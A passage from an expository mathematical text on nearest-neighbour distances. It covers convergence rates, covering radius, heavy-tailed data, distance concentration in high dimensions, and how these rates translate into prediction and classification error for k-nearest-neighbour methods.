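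The main step is to show that unusually large distances add little. For the average distance it works as follows. Choose a large number T and consider the points with R_i > T n^(-1/d). For each of them, R_i is less than R_i^d divided by (T n^(-1/d))^(d − 1). Since the average of R_i^d is at most (2√d)^d/(n + 1), these points contribute at most

(2√d)^d / T^(d − 1) × n^(-1/d)

to the average distance. In two or more dimensions, a large enough T makes this an arbitrarily small fraction of n^(-1/d). The remaining points all have distances on the scale n^(-1/d), where the density is nearly constant around almost every point.

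If all the probability lies on a set of zero volume, the distribution has no density and the distance shrinks faster. Biau and Devroye prove that n^(1/d) R then tends to zero in probability. For example, points on a curve in a square have distances of order 1/n instead of n^(-1/2).

### Why no arrangement of training points does better

The previous section's lower bound for carefully placed training points assumed uniform data. It extends to any test-point distribution whose density never exceeds M, even when someone places the n training points with full knowledge of that distribution.

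The balls of radius r around the training points again have a total volume of at most n V_d r^d, so the test point falls inside one of them with probability at most n M V_d r^d. Hence

P(distance > r) ≥ 1 − n M V_d r^d.

The right-hand side falls to zero at r₁ = (n M V_d)^(-1/d). Integrating it from 0 to r₁ gives r₁ − r₁/(d + 1), so

E[distance] ≥ d/(d + 1) × (n M V_d)^(-1/d).

For uniform data on a region of volume 1, M = 1 and this is the bound from the previous section. Without edge effects, the average nearest-neighbour distance for random points is (1 + 1/d) Γ(1 + 1/d) times the bound, which is 1.33 times in two dimensions and 1.19 times in three. In ten dimensions the ratio is only 1.05, and making the random sample about 60% larger would reduce the average distance as much as ideal placement would.

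Engineers call this problem vector quantization. To send a measurement over a channel, they replace it with the closest entry in a codebook of n points and transmit only that entry's number. Clarkson defines the quantization error as the smallest average penalty for this replacement that any codebook of size n can achieve. When the penalty is the distance between the measurement and its entry, the inequality above gives a lower limit on the quantization error.

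The density need not have a maximum. Choose M large enough that the test point lands where the density is at most M with probability a, say 1/2. Counting only those test points, the same integration gives

E[distance] ≥ d/(d + 1) × a^(1 + 1/d) × (n M V_d)^(-1/d).

So for every distribution with a density, the average distance shrinks no faster than n^(-1/d), even with the best choice of training points. For random training points, Liitiäinen gives a version that replaces M with the integral of f^2. Its constant is smaller by a factor of about √3 in high dimension. He also shows that for uniform data on a region of volume 1, whatever its shape, the exact formula for the wrapped cube is a lower bound at every n.

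### The worst-served point

A guarantee at every location requires knowing the covering radius, the largest distance from any point of the space to its nearest training point. If n balls of this radius cover a region of volume 1, their total volume must be at least 1, so the covering radius is at least (n V_d)^(-1/d) however the points are arranged. *Points on Manifolds with Asymptotically Optimal Covering Radius* (Breger, Ehler and Gräf, 2016) uses the same volume count on curved spaces.

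Random points do slightly worse than this. Reznikov and Saff prove that for n points drawn uniformly from a closed smooth surface of dimension d and total volume A,

E[covering radius] × (n / log n)^(1/d) → (A/V_d)^(1/d).

For spheres, this confirms a conjecture that Johann Brauchart and colleagues based on a heuristic argument and numerical experiments. Previously, mathematicians had a proof only for the circle.

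The logarithm arises because random points often land in regions that already contain one. If the space is divided into m equally likely cells, m deliberately placed points can occupy every cell, but it takes about m log m random points to do the same. Covering a d-dimensional space to within ε therefore takes on the order of ε^(-d) log(1/ε) random points, compared with ε^(-d) well-placed ones.

Reznikov and Saff make this precise with a union bound, which says that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. We again assume that every ball of radius r in the support has probability at least c r^d. We choose as many points of the support as possible that are at least r/2 apart. Every other point of the support is then within r/2 of a chosen point, since otherwise we could have added it. The balls of radius r/4 around the chosen points do not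 overlap, and each has probability at least c (r/4)^d, so there are at most 4^d/(c r^d) chosen points.

Suppose now that the covering radius exceeds r. Some location then has no training point within r, so the chosen point nearest to it has none within r/2. For any given chosen point this happens with probability at most exp(−n c (r/2)^d), and adding up the probabilities gives

P(covering radius > r) ≤ 4^d/(c r^d) × exp(−n c (r/2)^d).

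At distances near n^(-1/d), the first factor is of order n. The exponential must be small enough to offset it, so n c (r/2)^d must be about log n or more, and r must be of order (log n / n)^(1/d). The ball-mass proof for the average distance has the same exponential without the factor in front, because it concerns one test point instead of all locations.

The logarithm cannot be removed, because Reznikov and Saff prove a matching lower bound. They take of order n/log n balls that do not overlap, each with a probability slightly below (log n)/n, chosen so that any given ball stays empty with a chance of about (log n)^(3/2)/n. The expected number of empty balls is then of order √(log n), which grows with n, and they prove that the chance of at least one empty ball tends to 1.

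Distances between training points follow a similar pattern. The ball around a training point that reaches its nearest neighbour contains probability greater than (t + log n)/n with a chance of about e^(-t)/n, so about e^(-t) of the n balls are expected to be this large. Henze and Otto (2021), in *Limit laws for large kth-nearest neighbor balls*, prove that for balls reaching the k-th neighbour, the number of unusually large ones follows a Poisson distribution in the limit, the standard distribution for counts of rare, nearly independent events. The most isolated training point is thus also at a distance of order (log n / n)^(1/d) from its nearest neighbour when the density stays between positive bounds.

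The covering radius exceeds the average distance by a smaller factor in higher dimensions. On the wrapped cube with a million training points, the leading terms give a covering radius of 14 times the average distance in one dimension, 4.2 times in two and 1.4 times in ten. These ratios are approximate because the theorem's upper estimate includes a correction to log n of order log log n, which is still considerable at a million points.

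Edges matter more here than for the average. For the unit cube in two or more dimensions, Reznikov and Saff find that

E[covering radius] × (n / log n)^(1/d) → (2^(d − 1)/(d V_d))^(1/d).

The formula reflects a trade-off between how likely a location's surroundings are to be empty and how many such locations exist. A small ball centred on an edge of the cube has only 1/2^(d − 1) of its volume inside, so it is much more likely to be empty than a ball in the interior. But there are only about n^(1/d) separate places along the edges, which reduces log n to (log n)/d. In three or more dimensions the first effect is larger, and for d = 10 the limit is 1.48 times that of the wrapped cube. In two dimensions the effects cancel, so the edges of a square don't change the limit.

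Sparse spots have an even greater effect. With the density 2x on the interval from 0 to 1, the nearest of n training points to 0 is on average about 0.89/√n away. The covering radius therefore shrinks no faster than n^(-1/2), while the average distance shrinks as 1/n. In an extreme case from Reznikov and Saff, the space is the interval from 0 to 1 together with the isolated point 2, and no training point ever lands on 2. The covering radius is then at least 1 for every n. If the point 2 has any positive probability, training points eventually land on it and the rate returns to (log n)/n.

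Careful placement of the points can remove the logarithm. Breger and colleagues study cubatures, sets of weighted points that give the exact integral of every function in a certain smooth class. They prove that if the weights are positive and the number of points is of the smallest possible order for the class, the covering radius is of order n^(-1/d). Good placement therefore reduces the nearest-neighbour distance at the worst location by a factor that grows with n, but reduces the average distance by only a constant factor.

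### When the data have no bounds

The covering and packing proofs both assume bounded data. Without this assumption, the average distance can shrink more slowly than n^(-1/d). One example is a real-valued quantity X that exceeds t with probability 1/t^2 for every t ≥ 1. Its mean is 2, but its variance is infinite. X has a Pareto distribution, a type economists use to model large incomes.

As in the packing proof, we consider all n + 1 draws together. The nearest neighbour of the largest draw is the second largest, and the gap between them averages about 0.89√n. The test point is the largest draw with probability 1/(n + 1), so this case alone makes the average nearest-neighbour distance at least about 0.89/√n. For an upper bound, each gap between adjacent draws can be the nearest-neighbour distance of at most two points, so the distances add up to at most twice the range of the data. The range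 averages less than 1.8√n for large n, so the average distance is below 3.6/√n.

So the rate is n^(-1/2), the same as for bounded data in two dimensions. Ten times the data cuts the average distance by 68% instead of 90%. Biau and Devroye point out that the average squared distance is at least 1/(n + 1) times the average squared gap between the two largest draws. For this distribution the average squared gap is infinite, so the average squared distance is infinite for any number of training points.

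Outliers slow the fall in the average distance, but most test points are unaffected, and the median distance still falls as 1/n. Half of all draws are below 1.41, where the expected distance to the nearest training point is at most about 0.71/n. With a million training points, this is 0.0000007, less than a thousandth of the overall average.

Lighter tails slow the shrinkage much less. For a normal distribution on a line, the range of n points grows only as √(log n), and the average nearest-neighbour distance is of order √(log n)/n.

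Suppose the data in d dimensions spread evenly in all directions, and the probability that a point lies farther than t from the origin is of order 1/t^a. If a is less than d/(d − 1), then by the previous section's estimate for outliers, the average nearest-neighbour distance shrinks as n^(-(1 − 1/a)), which is slower than n^(-1/d). In two dimensions with a = 1.5, the average distance falls as n^(-1/3), so halving it takes eight times the data instead of four. In ten dimensions, heavy tails slow the average only if a is below about 1.11, which is close to the value of 1 at which the mean distance from the origin becomes infinite. The threshold is this low because the n^(-1/10) rate is already so slow that outliers rarely make it worse.

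## What happens when the dimension is too high for the sample?

The limits in the previous two sections keep d fixed while n grows, and we cannot tell from them how large n must be before they are accurate. In high dimension, the required n can exceed the size of any real data set. For uniform data in a 100-dimensional cube, the nearest-neighbour distance starts to follow n^(-1/100) closely only at around 10^70 training points. With far fewer points, the distance falls at a different rate, and the nearest training point is not much closer than a typical one.

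### A cube with 100 dimensions

The exact formula for uniform data assumes that a ball of volume 1 contains all the data. This is false in 100 dimensions, even for the wrapped cube, so the formula fails here. The ball has a radius of about 2.49, while the unit cube's faces are 0.5 from its centre and its corners are 5 from it. When centred in the cube, the ball therefore sticks out through all 200 faces without reaching the corners, and by a normal approximation it covers only about 0.2% of the cube.

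Weber, Schek and Blott, in *A Quantitative Analysis and Performance Study for Similarity-Search Methods in High-Dimensional Spaces*, calculated how many points must be drawn uniformly from a cube for the largest ball inside it to contain one point on average. It takes about 400 points in 10 dimensions, 41 million in 20 and 5 × 10^69 in 100.

The squared distance between two uniform random points in the unit cube is a sum of d independent squared differences, one per coordinate. Each has mean 1/6 and variance 7/180, so the squared distance has mean d/6 and standard deviation √(7d/180). For d = 100 these are 16.7 and 1.97, so a typical distance is about √16.7 ≈ 4.08, with a standard deviation of only about 0.24.

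He, Kumar and Chang (2012), in *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search*, estimate the nearest distance by treating this sum as a normal variable. In the cube their formula is approximately

nearest distance / typical distance ≈ √(1 − z √(1.4/d)),

where a normal variable falls more than z standard deviations below its mean with probability 1/n. For a million points z is 4.75, and the ratio for d = 100 is about 0.66.

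This estimate is somewhat low because the sum of squares is less likely to be very small than a normal variable with the same mean and variance. Pestov (2008), in *Lower Bounds on Performance of Metric Tree Indexing Schemes*, drew 10,000 points from a 50-dimensional cube and found a median nearest distance of 1.97 and a mean distance of 2.87. The ratio is 0.69, while the normal approximation gives 0.61. A saddlepoint approximation, which uses the actual distribution of each squared difference, gives a median of 1.98 for Pestov's case. For a million points in 100 dimensions, it gives about 2.94, or 72% of the typical distance. A ball of that radius has more than ten million times the volume of the cube, but contains only about a millionth of the cube.

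### The local slope

The rate at which the distance falls depends on how quickly a ball gains probability as it grows. Let F(r) be the probability within distance r of the test point. The nearest training point is typically at the distance where n F(r) is about 1, which means

log n + log F(r) ≈ 0.

Increasing log r by a small amount increases log F(r) by r F'(r)/F(r) times that amount. To keep the sum at zero, log n must fall by the same amount. The slope of log distance against log n is therefore about

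−1 / (r F'(r)/F(r)).

If F(r) = c r^d, the ratio r F'(r)/F(r) equals d at every radius, and the slope is −1/d. In general the ratio varies with r and acts as a local dimension at distance r. *LDReg* (2024), a paper on training neural networks without labels, credits the definition to Michael Houle, who uses the term "local intrinsic dimensionality" for the ratio's limit as r shrinks to zero.

For uniform data in a cube, the ratio r F'(r)/F(r) cannot exceed d. Because the cube is convex, straight lines from the test point to the part of the ball's surface inside the cube stay inside the cube. These lines fill a region of volume r F'(r)/d. The ball's share of the cube contains this region, so F(r) ≥ r F'(r)/d, which rearranges to the bound. The ratio equals d while the whole ball fits inside the cube and drops once the ball sticks out, because part of the ball's growth then adds only empty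 space.

The table shows the results of applying the saddlepoint approximation to a typical test point in the 100-dimensional cube. The second column gives the values from the large-n formula in the section on the exponent, for comparison.

| Training points | Distance from the n^(-1/d) formula | Approximate nearest distance | Share of typical distance | Local dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.31 | 3.34 | 82% | 49 |
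| 1,000,000 | 2.16 | 2.94 | 72% | 61 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 2.01 | 2.65 | 65% | 68 |

The formula underestimates both the distance and how quickly it falls. Going from one million points to ten million brings the nearest one about 3.6% closer, compared with 2.3% under the formula. Someone who measured the slope at a million points would conclude that the data had about 61 dimensions, and this estimate would reach about 95 only at 10^70 points. According to *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025), even good estimators tend to underestimate the dimension of balls and cubes for this reason.

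Edges also affect how much computation it takes to find the nearest neighbour. Arya, Mount and Narayan, in *Accounting for Boundary Effects in Nearest Neighbor Searching*, studied the case n = 2^d, which is common in vector quantization. Their algorithm divides the cube into one cell per data point and searches outwards from the test point, with distance measured by the largest difference in any coordinate. Earlier analyses ignored the edges and predicted that it would visit about 2^d cells. Because much of the search region lies outside the cube, the correct number grows only as 0.90 × 1.566^d, which is 55 times smaller in 16 dimensions.

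### When all distances become similar

A large local dimension also means that many points are nearly as close as the nearest one. *Unsupervised Feature Selection Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) describes r F'(r)/F(r), which measures local dimension, as the ratio of the relative gain in probability to a small relative increase in radius. With a local dimension of 61, a ball that is 1% wider holds about 1.8 times as many points on average.

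In the late 1990s, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved a general theorem about this effect. They keep n fixed, draw the test point independently of the training points, and let the dimension grow. Let D be the distance from the test point to one random training point. If, for some fixed power p > 0,

variance of D^p / (mean of D^p)^2 → 0,

then for every ε > 0 the probability that the farthest training point is at most 1 + ε times as far away as the nearest tends to 1.

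The proof starts from the condition, which implies that D^p divided by its mean converges to 1 in probability. Since n is fixed, the smallest and largest of the n ratios also converge to 1, and so does the farthest distance divided by the nearest.

The uniform cube meets the condition, since with p = 2 the relative variance is 1.4/d. The mean distance grows as √(d/6) while the standard deviation stays near 0.24, so the distances bunch together only relative to their mean. *Local Cluster Cardinality Estimation for Adaptive Mean Shift* (2025) derives a similar result for distributions that look the same in every direction, where the difference between the farthest and nearest distances tends to a constant that depends on n but not on d.

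Beyer and colleagues do not require the coordinates to be independent or to have equal variances. One of their examples has correlated coordinates with growing variances. In another, coordinate i is normal with variance 1/i, so later coordinates matter less and less. The relative variance still tends to zero, but extremely slowly. With a million coordinates it is about 0.016, roughly the same as for a uniform cube in 88 dimensions. One can therefore conclude little from the theorem about a particular data set without knowing its relative variance.

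To see how low a dimension is enough for the effect to appear, Beyer and colleagues simulated a million uniform points. Averaged over 1,000 test points, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, about ten times as far in ten dimensions, and four times as far in 20.

### How many points restore the contrast

If n grows with d, the nearest distance may still converge to the average distance, depending on whether the growth is exponential. Pestov (2010), in *Indexability, concentration, and VC theory*, calls this convergence the "empty space paradox". He proves it for a broad class of spaces when n grows faster than any power of d but more slowly than any exponential. For example, 2^(√d) points are too few to prevent it.

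In *New Instability Results for High Dimensional Nearest Neighbor Search*, Giannella (2009) considers densities on the unit cube whose maximum grows more slowly than any exponential in d. If n also grows more slowly than any exponential in d, the ratio of farthest to nearest distance tends to 1 for every test point in the cube. If n exceeds [4(1 + ε)]^d, then for all but a small set of test points, the probability that the ratio is above 1 + ε does not vanish as d grows. With ε = 0.1 and d = 100, the threshold is about 10^64 points.

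Giannella's threshold is sufficient but far from necessary for uniform data. In a high-dimensional cube, the ratio of nearest to typical distance depends almost entirely on (log n)/d, so it stays below 1 if n grows exponentially with d, at any rate. The saddlepoint approximation puts the nearest point at half the typical distance when n is of order 1.46^d, apart from a factor that grows slowly with d. For d = 100 this is about 10^17 points, far fewer than the 10^70 needed for the n^(-1/d) rate but still more than most data sets contain.

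### Which data escape

Data with few independent directions do not lose the contrast between the nearest and farthest distances, however many coordinates each point has. Beyer and colleagues placed points on a plane and recorded them with up to 100 coordinates. For every number of coordinates they tried, the ratio of farthest to nearest distance behaved as it does for two-dimensional data.

Real data often fall between the cases of points on a plane and points that fill the whole cube. For 95,000 image descriptors with 128 coordinates each, He and colleagues measured the ratio of the mean distance to the nearest distance. The ratio was 4.2, whereas the saddlepoint approximation gives about 1.3 for the same number of uniform points in 128 dimensions. For another type of descriptor, with 384 coordinates, the ratio was only 1.8.

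A low dimension at very small distances is not enough, however. Beyer and colleagues give the example of points drawn from the corners of a cube, which have dimension zero because they are a finite set. But squared distances between random corners have a relative variance of 1/d, even lower than the 1.4/d for the full cube. Unless n is close to 2^d, a test point rarely shares its corner with a training point, so the zero dimension has almost no effect on the nearest-neighbour distance.

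Clusters help if the test point falls inside one of them. The points in that cluster are then much closer to it than the rest, although its distances to them may all be about the same. If the test point falls outside every cluster, the clusters may be nearly equidistant from it. Weber and Zezula (1997), in *The Theory and Practice of Similarity Searches in High Dimensional Data Spaces*, tested a search tree on 10,000 vectors. For uniform data in 20 dimensions, finding the ten nearest neighbours took up to 90% of the possible distance calculations. With five clusters, it took at most about 20% in 20 to 200 dimensions, which is roughly the number needed to check every point in one cluster.

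Contrast also depends on how a search system combines distances. Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality*, study searches that represent each document as a set of vectors. Matching each query vector to its closest document vector and summing the distances preserves contrast under certain conditions, while averaging over all pairs can destroy it. They also show that a large enough penalty for documents that fail a filter, such as a required product category, can create contrast where there was none.

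Even when the relative gap between the nearest and farthest points vanishes, the nearest point can still be the correct match. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) simulates a noisy observation that should match one particular point, with the true distances growing at different rates as dimensions are added. The relative gap vanished at every rate, but above a certain rate the nearest point was still the correct one almost every time.

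### Two different curses

People use "curse of dimensionality" both for the slow fall in distance as n grows and for the loss of contrast as d grows.

The 1990 analysis by Snapp and colleagues, introduced in the first section, concerns how slowly the nearest-neighbour classifier's error falls with n. The classifier errs when a test point and its neighbour have different labels. As the neighbour gets closer, the probability of error approaches a limit, and the excess over that limit depends on how the class probabilities change between the two points. The neighbour is almost equally likely to lie in any direction, so changes proportional to the displacement largely cancel. The remaining terms are proportional to the squared distance, so the excess error falls as a n^(-2/d), for some constant a. To bring the excess below δ, n must exceed about (a/δ)^(d/2). Without smooth class probabilities,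 convergence can be arbitrarily slow even in one dimension.

This result also applies only when n is large enough for the dimension, because the term a n^(-2/d) is just the first correction in a series of powers of n^(-2/d). With a million points in 100 dimensions, n^(-2/d) is still 0.76, so later terms may matter as much as the first. The simulations by Snapp and colleagues stopped at five dimensions, where 200 points are enough to reduce n^(-2/d) to 0.12.

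Either curse can occur without the other. In Beyer and colleagues' simulation with ten dimensions and a million points, the farthest point was about ten times as far away as the nearest, but halving the nearest distance takes roughly a thousand times as much data. For the opposite case, suppose the data consist of 1,000 equally likely categories, each at distance 1 from all the others. With 100 training points, about 90% of test points belong to a category missing from the training set and are therefore equally far from every training point. With 10,000 training points, almost every test point has an exact match, so the average nearest-neighbour distance is only about 0.00005.

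## How does distance become prediction error?

When the nearest-neighbour distance falls as n^(-1/d), the squared prediction error may fall as n^(-2/d), n^(-4/d) or n^(-2/(d+2)), among other rates. The exponent depends on how smooth the target is, how the predictor uses nearby labels, how we measure error and whether the labels contain noise. We write m(x) for the target function, which is the average label at x, and L for the Lipschitz constant of m. The first section called this constant K, but we use L here because k now counts neighbours.

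### Copying exact labels

When the labels are exact, copying the nearest one gives an error of at most L × R, as in the thermometer example. The average absolute error is therefore at most L × E[R], which is of order n^(-1/d), and the average squared error is at most L² × E[R²], which is of order n^(-2/d). In ten dimensions, ten times the data lowers the first bound by 21% and the second by 37%. The percentages differ only because the second bound is in squared units.

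Rougher functions have smaller exponents. Suppose that |m(x) − m(y)| ≤ L |x − y|^s for some s between 0 and 1, a property known as Hölder continuity. The square root near zero is an example with s = 1/2, where halving the distance lowers the bound by only 29%. *Speeding up Monte Carlo Integration* (2023) assumes that every ball of radius r in the support has probability at least c r^d, as in the ball-mass proof, and obtains

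(average of |error|^p)^(1/p) ≤ L × Γ(1 + sp/d)^(1/p) × (c n)^(-s/d)

at every test point and for every power p ≥ 1.

These are upper bounds, but the exponent is usually right for a single neighbour. Biau and Devroye work out the distribution of the error at a point where m has a non-zero slope. Close to such a point m is nearly linear, so the error is roughly the slope times the uphill part of the displacement. The neighbour lies at distance R in a random direction, and the uphill part of a random unit vector has a mean square of 1/d. The typical error is therefore about slope × R / √d. In ten dimensions this is 32% of the error from a neighbour directly uphill at the same distance, but it still falls as n^(-1/d).

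### Using the slope as well

A predictor can do better than copying if m is smooth enough to have a slope that changes gradually. Let x₀ be the nearest training point, and suppose that the second derivative of m in any direction is at most M. Taylor's theorem then gives

m(x) = m(x₀) + slope at x₀ × (x − x₀) + remainder, with |remainder| ≤ (M/2) R².

Someone who knew the slope at x₀ could therefore predict m(x) with an error of order R². The squared error is then of order R⁴, which averages to n^(-4/d).

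The training data contain labels but not slopes, so the predictor has to estimate the slope from several neighbours. A linear function in d dimensions has d + 1 coefficients, so fitting one takes at least d + 1 points. In ten dimensions that is 11 neighbours, and the eleventh is on average only about a third farther away than the first, so the exponent stays the same. The constant factor in the error can still be large, because the fit becomes unstable if the neighbours lie close to a lower-dimensional plane. Practical methods use more than the minimum number of points. One of them, moving least squares, fits a new low-degree polynomial at each test point and gives closer training points more weight.

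By the same reasoning, if m has s bounded derivatives and the predictor fits polynomials of degree s − 1, the local error is of order R^s and the average squared error is of order n^(-2s/d). Liu fits a polynomial in each cell of a grid and derives the general rate n^(-qs/d) for the average qth power of the error.

| Predictor | Local error | Exponent for absolute error | Exponent for squared error |
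|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the nearest label | R | 1/d | 2/d |
| Local linear fit | R² | 2/d | 4/d |
| Local quadratic fit | R³ | 3/d | 6/d |

This is why papers differ on whether the exponent is 1/d, 2/d or 4/d. A measured exponent of 0.2 would indicate 5 dimensions for copying with absolute error, 10 for copying with squared error, and 20 for a local linear fit with squared error. Many neural networks output probabilities and are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. Liu notes that close to the correct probabilities, the excess of this loss over its minimum behaves like a squared error, so the last column applies. Bahri and colleagues similarly expand a trained network's loss around the nearest training point and also get 2/d or 4/d.

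The larger exponents apply only if the target is smooth. In *Nonparametric estimation of a function from noiseless observations at random points*, Bauer, Devroye and colleagues (2017) compared a spline, a surface made of smoothly joined polynomial pieces, with three standard methods. They drew up to 200 random points in a square, recorded exact function values and measured the largest error on a fine grid. When the target was a cubic polynomial, the spline's median error with 200 points was about 0.00000000003, while the other methods had errors between 0.03 and 0.15. When the target had a sharp crease, the spline did worst, with an error of 0.18, while the other methods had errors between 0.04 and 0.09.

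Bauer and his co-authors also prove that the spline's largest error falls as (log n / n)^(s/d) for any smoothness s. The logarithm comes from the covering radius, since the worst prediction tends to occur in the largest gap between training points. It disappears for many averaged errors. *Random points are optimal for the approximation of Sobolev functions* (2020) shows that random points match the best-placed ones, up to a constant factor, if the measure of error is less strict than the measure of smoothness.

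### Why averaging can help even without noise

Biau and Devroye show that in more than two dimensions, using more than the nearest neighbour can reduce prediction error even with exact labels, at least for a twice-differentiable target and a test point away from the edges.

Each neighbour's label is too high or too low depending on whether the neighbour lies uphill or downhill. These errors have random signs, so averaging k of them shrinks the result by a factor of √k. Using k neighbours also increases the distances, but only by a factor of about k^(1/d). The slope therefore contributes an error of order

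(1/√k) × (k/n)^(1/d),

which falls as k grows if d is greater than 2. What stops k from growing forever is the curvature of m, together with any change in the density of the data. Their effects do not cancel, and they contribute an error of order (k/n)^(2/d).

The two terms are equal when k is of order n^(2/(d+2)). The squared error then falls as n^(-4/(d+2)), compared with n^(-2/d) for a single neighbour. In ten dimensions, averaging raises the exponent from 0.20 to 0.33, even though it never estimates a slope. A local linear fit raises it further, to 0.40.

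### What a noisy label costs

Now suppose that each label equals m(x) plus random noise with mean zero and variance σ². The expected squared error on a new label splits into two parts:

σ² + (average squared difference between the prediction and m(x)).

The σ² term is the irreducible loss, which no amount of data removes because the new label is itself random. In the rest of this section, "squared error" means only the remaining part of the loss, which can shrink.

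Copying one neighbour also copies its noise, however close it is, so the squared error levels off at the noise variance σ² as the sample grows. Averaging a fixed number k of neighbours lowers this floor to σ²/k. *On k-nearest-neighbor regression in metric spaces* (Györfi, Pestov and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case in which each label is +1 or −1, decided by a fair coin flip. The target is zero everywhere, so distance does not affect the squared error, which is exactly 1/k for any number of training points.

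The classification version of this floor is Cover and Hart's result from the first section, that with unlimited data the nearest-neighbour rule errs at most about twice as often as the best possible classifier. Davenport and Romberg (2017) give the reasoning in a few lines of their lecture notes. Let η be the probability that a point at x belongs to class 1. The best classifier picks the likelier class and errs with probability A = min(η, 1 − η). With unlimited data the nearest neighbour is so close that its label is also 1 with probability η, independently of the test label. The copied label is wrong when the two labels differ, which has probability

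η(1 − η) + (1 − η)η = 2η(1 − η) = 2A(1 − A).

This is at most 2A. Averaging over x gives a sharper bound. Let p be the average of A, which is the best classifier's error rate. The average of A² is at least p², so the nearest-neighbour rule errs with probability at most 2p − 2p² = 2p(1 − p).

Equality requires the uncertainty to be the same everywhere. If 20% of the points have coin-flip labels and the rest have labels that are certain, the best classifier and the nearest-neighbour rule both err 10% of the time, because every method errs half the time on a coin flip.

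The argument assumes that η at the neighbour approaches η at x, which is obvious only if η is continuous. Biau and Devroye prove that it holds for every distribution in d dimensions. They replace η with a continuous function that is close to it on average, then show that the neighbours don't come disproportionately from the few places where the replacement is poor. To show this, they divide the space around a training point into narrow cones and prove that the point can be the nearest neighbour of only a limited number of other sample points (at most two on a line). There is no such bound in infinite-dimensional spaces. In one such space, Györfi and colleagues describe a bell-shaped distribution and a class with positive probability whose members are surrounded, at close range, almost entirely by the other class.

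When labels are nearly certain, using a few more neighbours removes most of the excess over the best possible error rate. If every point has a 1% chance of the unexpected label, Biau and Devroye's formulas give an error rate of 1.98% for one neighbour and 1.03% for a majority vote among three. For any distribution and any odd k, the limiting excess is at most 1/√(ek), which is about six percentage points for k = 101.

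### Choosing the number of neighbours

To make the noise vanish, k has to grow with n. But a larger k also brings in more distant points. For fixed positions of the training points, the error of the k-neighbour average is the sum of

- the average of k independent noise terms, which has mean zero and variance σ²/k, and
- the average of m(X_i) − m(x) over the k neighbours, which is at most L times the distance to the k-th neighbour.

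The noise has mean zero, so the cross term disappears when we square the sum and average. The ball that reaches the k-th neighbour contains a share of about k/n of the probability, so its radius is of order (k/n)^(1/d). With a constant C that depends on the distribution of the points,

squared error ≤ σ²/k + C L² (k/n)^(2/d).

The first term falls with k and the second rises. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives

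k = (dσ² / (2CL²))^(d/(d+2)) × n^(2/(d+2)),

and substituting this back gives a squared error of order

(σ²)^(2/(d+2)) × L^(2d/(d+2)) × n^(-2/(d+2)).

In high dimension, the bound depends much more on L than on the noise variance. In ten dimensions, halving L lowers the bound by 69%, while halving the noise variance lowers it by only 11%. The best k is also small in this case. It grows as n^(1/6), so for a million training points it is about ten multiplied by a constant.

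If the noise is weak or n is small, the formula may give a k below 1. One neighbour is then the best choice, and the error falls as n^(-2/d) until the error from distance is no longer large compared with the noise. The same data set can therefore show the noise-free exponent while n is small and a smaller one as n grows. Nobody knows σ² and L in practice, so Biau and Devroye recommend setting aside some of the data and choosing the k that predicts it best.

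Biau and Devroye prove the n^(-2/(d+2)) bound for every distribution on the unit cube in two or more dimensions. In one dimension their bound is n^(-1/2) instead of n^(-2/3), because the distance is squared and a bound for all distributions has to be weaker when the power exceeds d. Györfi and colleagues extend the rate to unbounded data by changing the smoothness condition. They limit the difference between m(x) and m(z) by a power of the probability of the ball centred at x that reaches z, instead of by the distance. The fraction k/n then enters the bound directly and outliers don't worsen it, but the target has to vary more slowly where data are sparse.

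Smoother targets also allow faster rates when the labels are noisy. Bauer and colleagues cite n^(-2s/(2s+d)) as the best rate for smoothness s, which is n^(-2/(d+2)) for s = 1 and n^(-4/(d+4)) for s = 2. Plain averaging reaches the rate for s = 2 at interior points, where slope errors cancel. Near an edge, all the neighbours lie on one side, so the errors add up. According to *Rates of convergence for nearest neighbor estimators with the smoother regression function* (2011), plain averaging on a cube cannot reach the best overall rate once s exceeds 1.5. This is because, if the neighbours lie within a distance h, a fraction of about h of the test points lie that close to an edge, and each has a squared error of order h². Together they add about h³ to the average squared error, which is the order of error that a target with s = 1.5 would give everywhere.

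### The same problem in ten dimensions

If the squared error falls as n^(-α), halving it takes 2^(1/α) times the data. For d = 10 the rates above give the following.

| Labels | Method and target | Exponent α | Data to halve the squared error | Data to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | One neighbour, Lipschitz target | 2/d = 0.20 | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| Exact | Growing k, twice-differentiable target, interior points | 4/(d+2) = 0.33 | 8 times | 1,000 times |
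| Exact | Local linear fit, twice-differentiable target | 4/d = 0.40 | 5.7 times | about 320 times |
| Noisy | Growing k, Lipschitz target | 2/(d+2) = 0.17 | 64 times | 1,000,000 times |
| Noisy | Best rate for s = 2 | 4/(d+4) = 0.29 | 11 times | about 3,200 times |

In ten dimensions, halving the squared error takes 64 times as much data. Halving the noise term takes twice as many neighbours, and halving the squared error from distance requires the share k/n to be 32 times smaller. With k twice as large, n has to be 64 times as large. In d dimensions the factor is 2 × 2^(d/2) for a Lipschitz target. Noise contributes the first 2, whatever the dimension, and distance contributes the rest. Someone with a million examples and exact labels would need 32 million to halve the squared error by copying the nearest example's label, but only 5.7 million if the target is smooth enough for a local linear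 fit.

### When only the class matters

A classifier outputs a class, so a small error in an estimated probability matters only if it changes the predicted class. This can make classification harder or much easier than the rates above imply.

When labels are exact and two classes meet at a smooth boundary, copying the nearest label fails only if the neighbour lies across the boundary. The test point must then be closer to the boundary than R, its distance to the neighbour. Such points form a layer whose thickness is of order n^(-1/d), so the error rate also falls as n^(-1/d). In ten dimensions, halving the error rate takes about 1,000 times as much data. This rate is slower than the n^(-2/d) that Snapp and colleagues found for smooth class probabilities, because here the label jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary, so the target is not Lipschitz.

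Now suppose that the classes are separated by a margin, so that points of different classes are always at least γ apart. A training point closer than γ must have the correct label. Copying can fail only if there is no such point, and by the ball-mass argument this has probability at most

(1 − c γ^d)^n ≤ exp(−n c γ^d).

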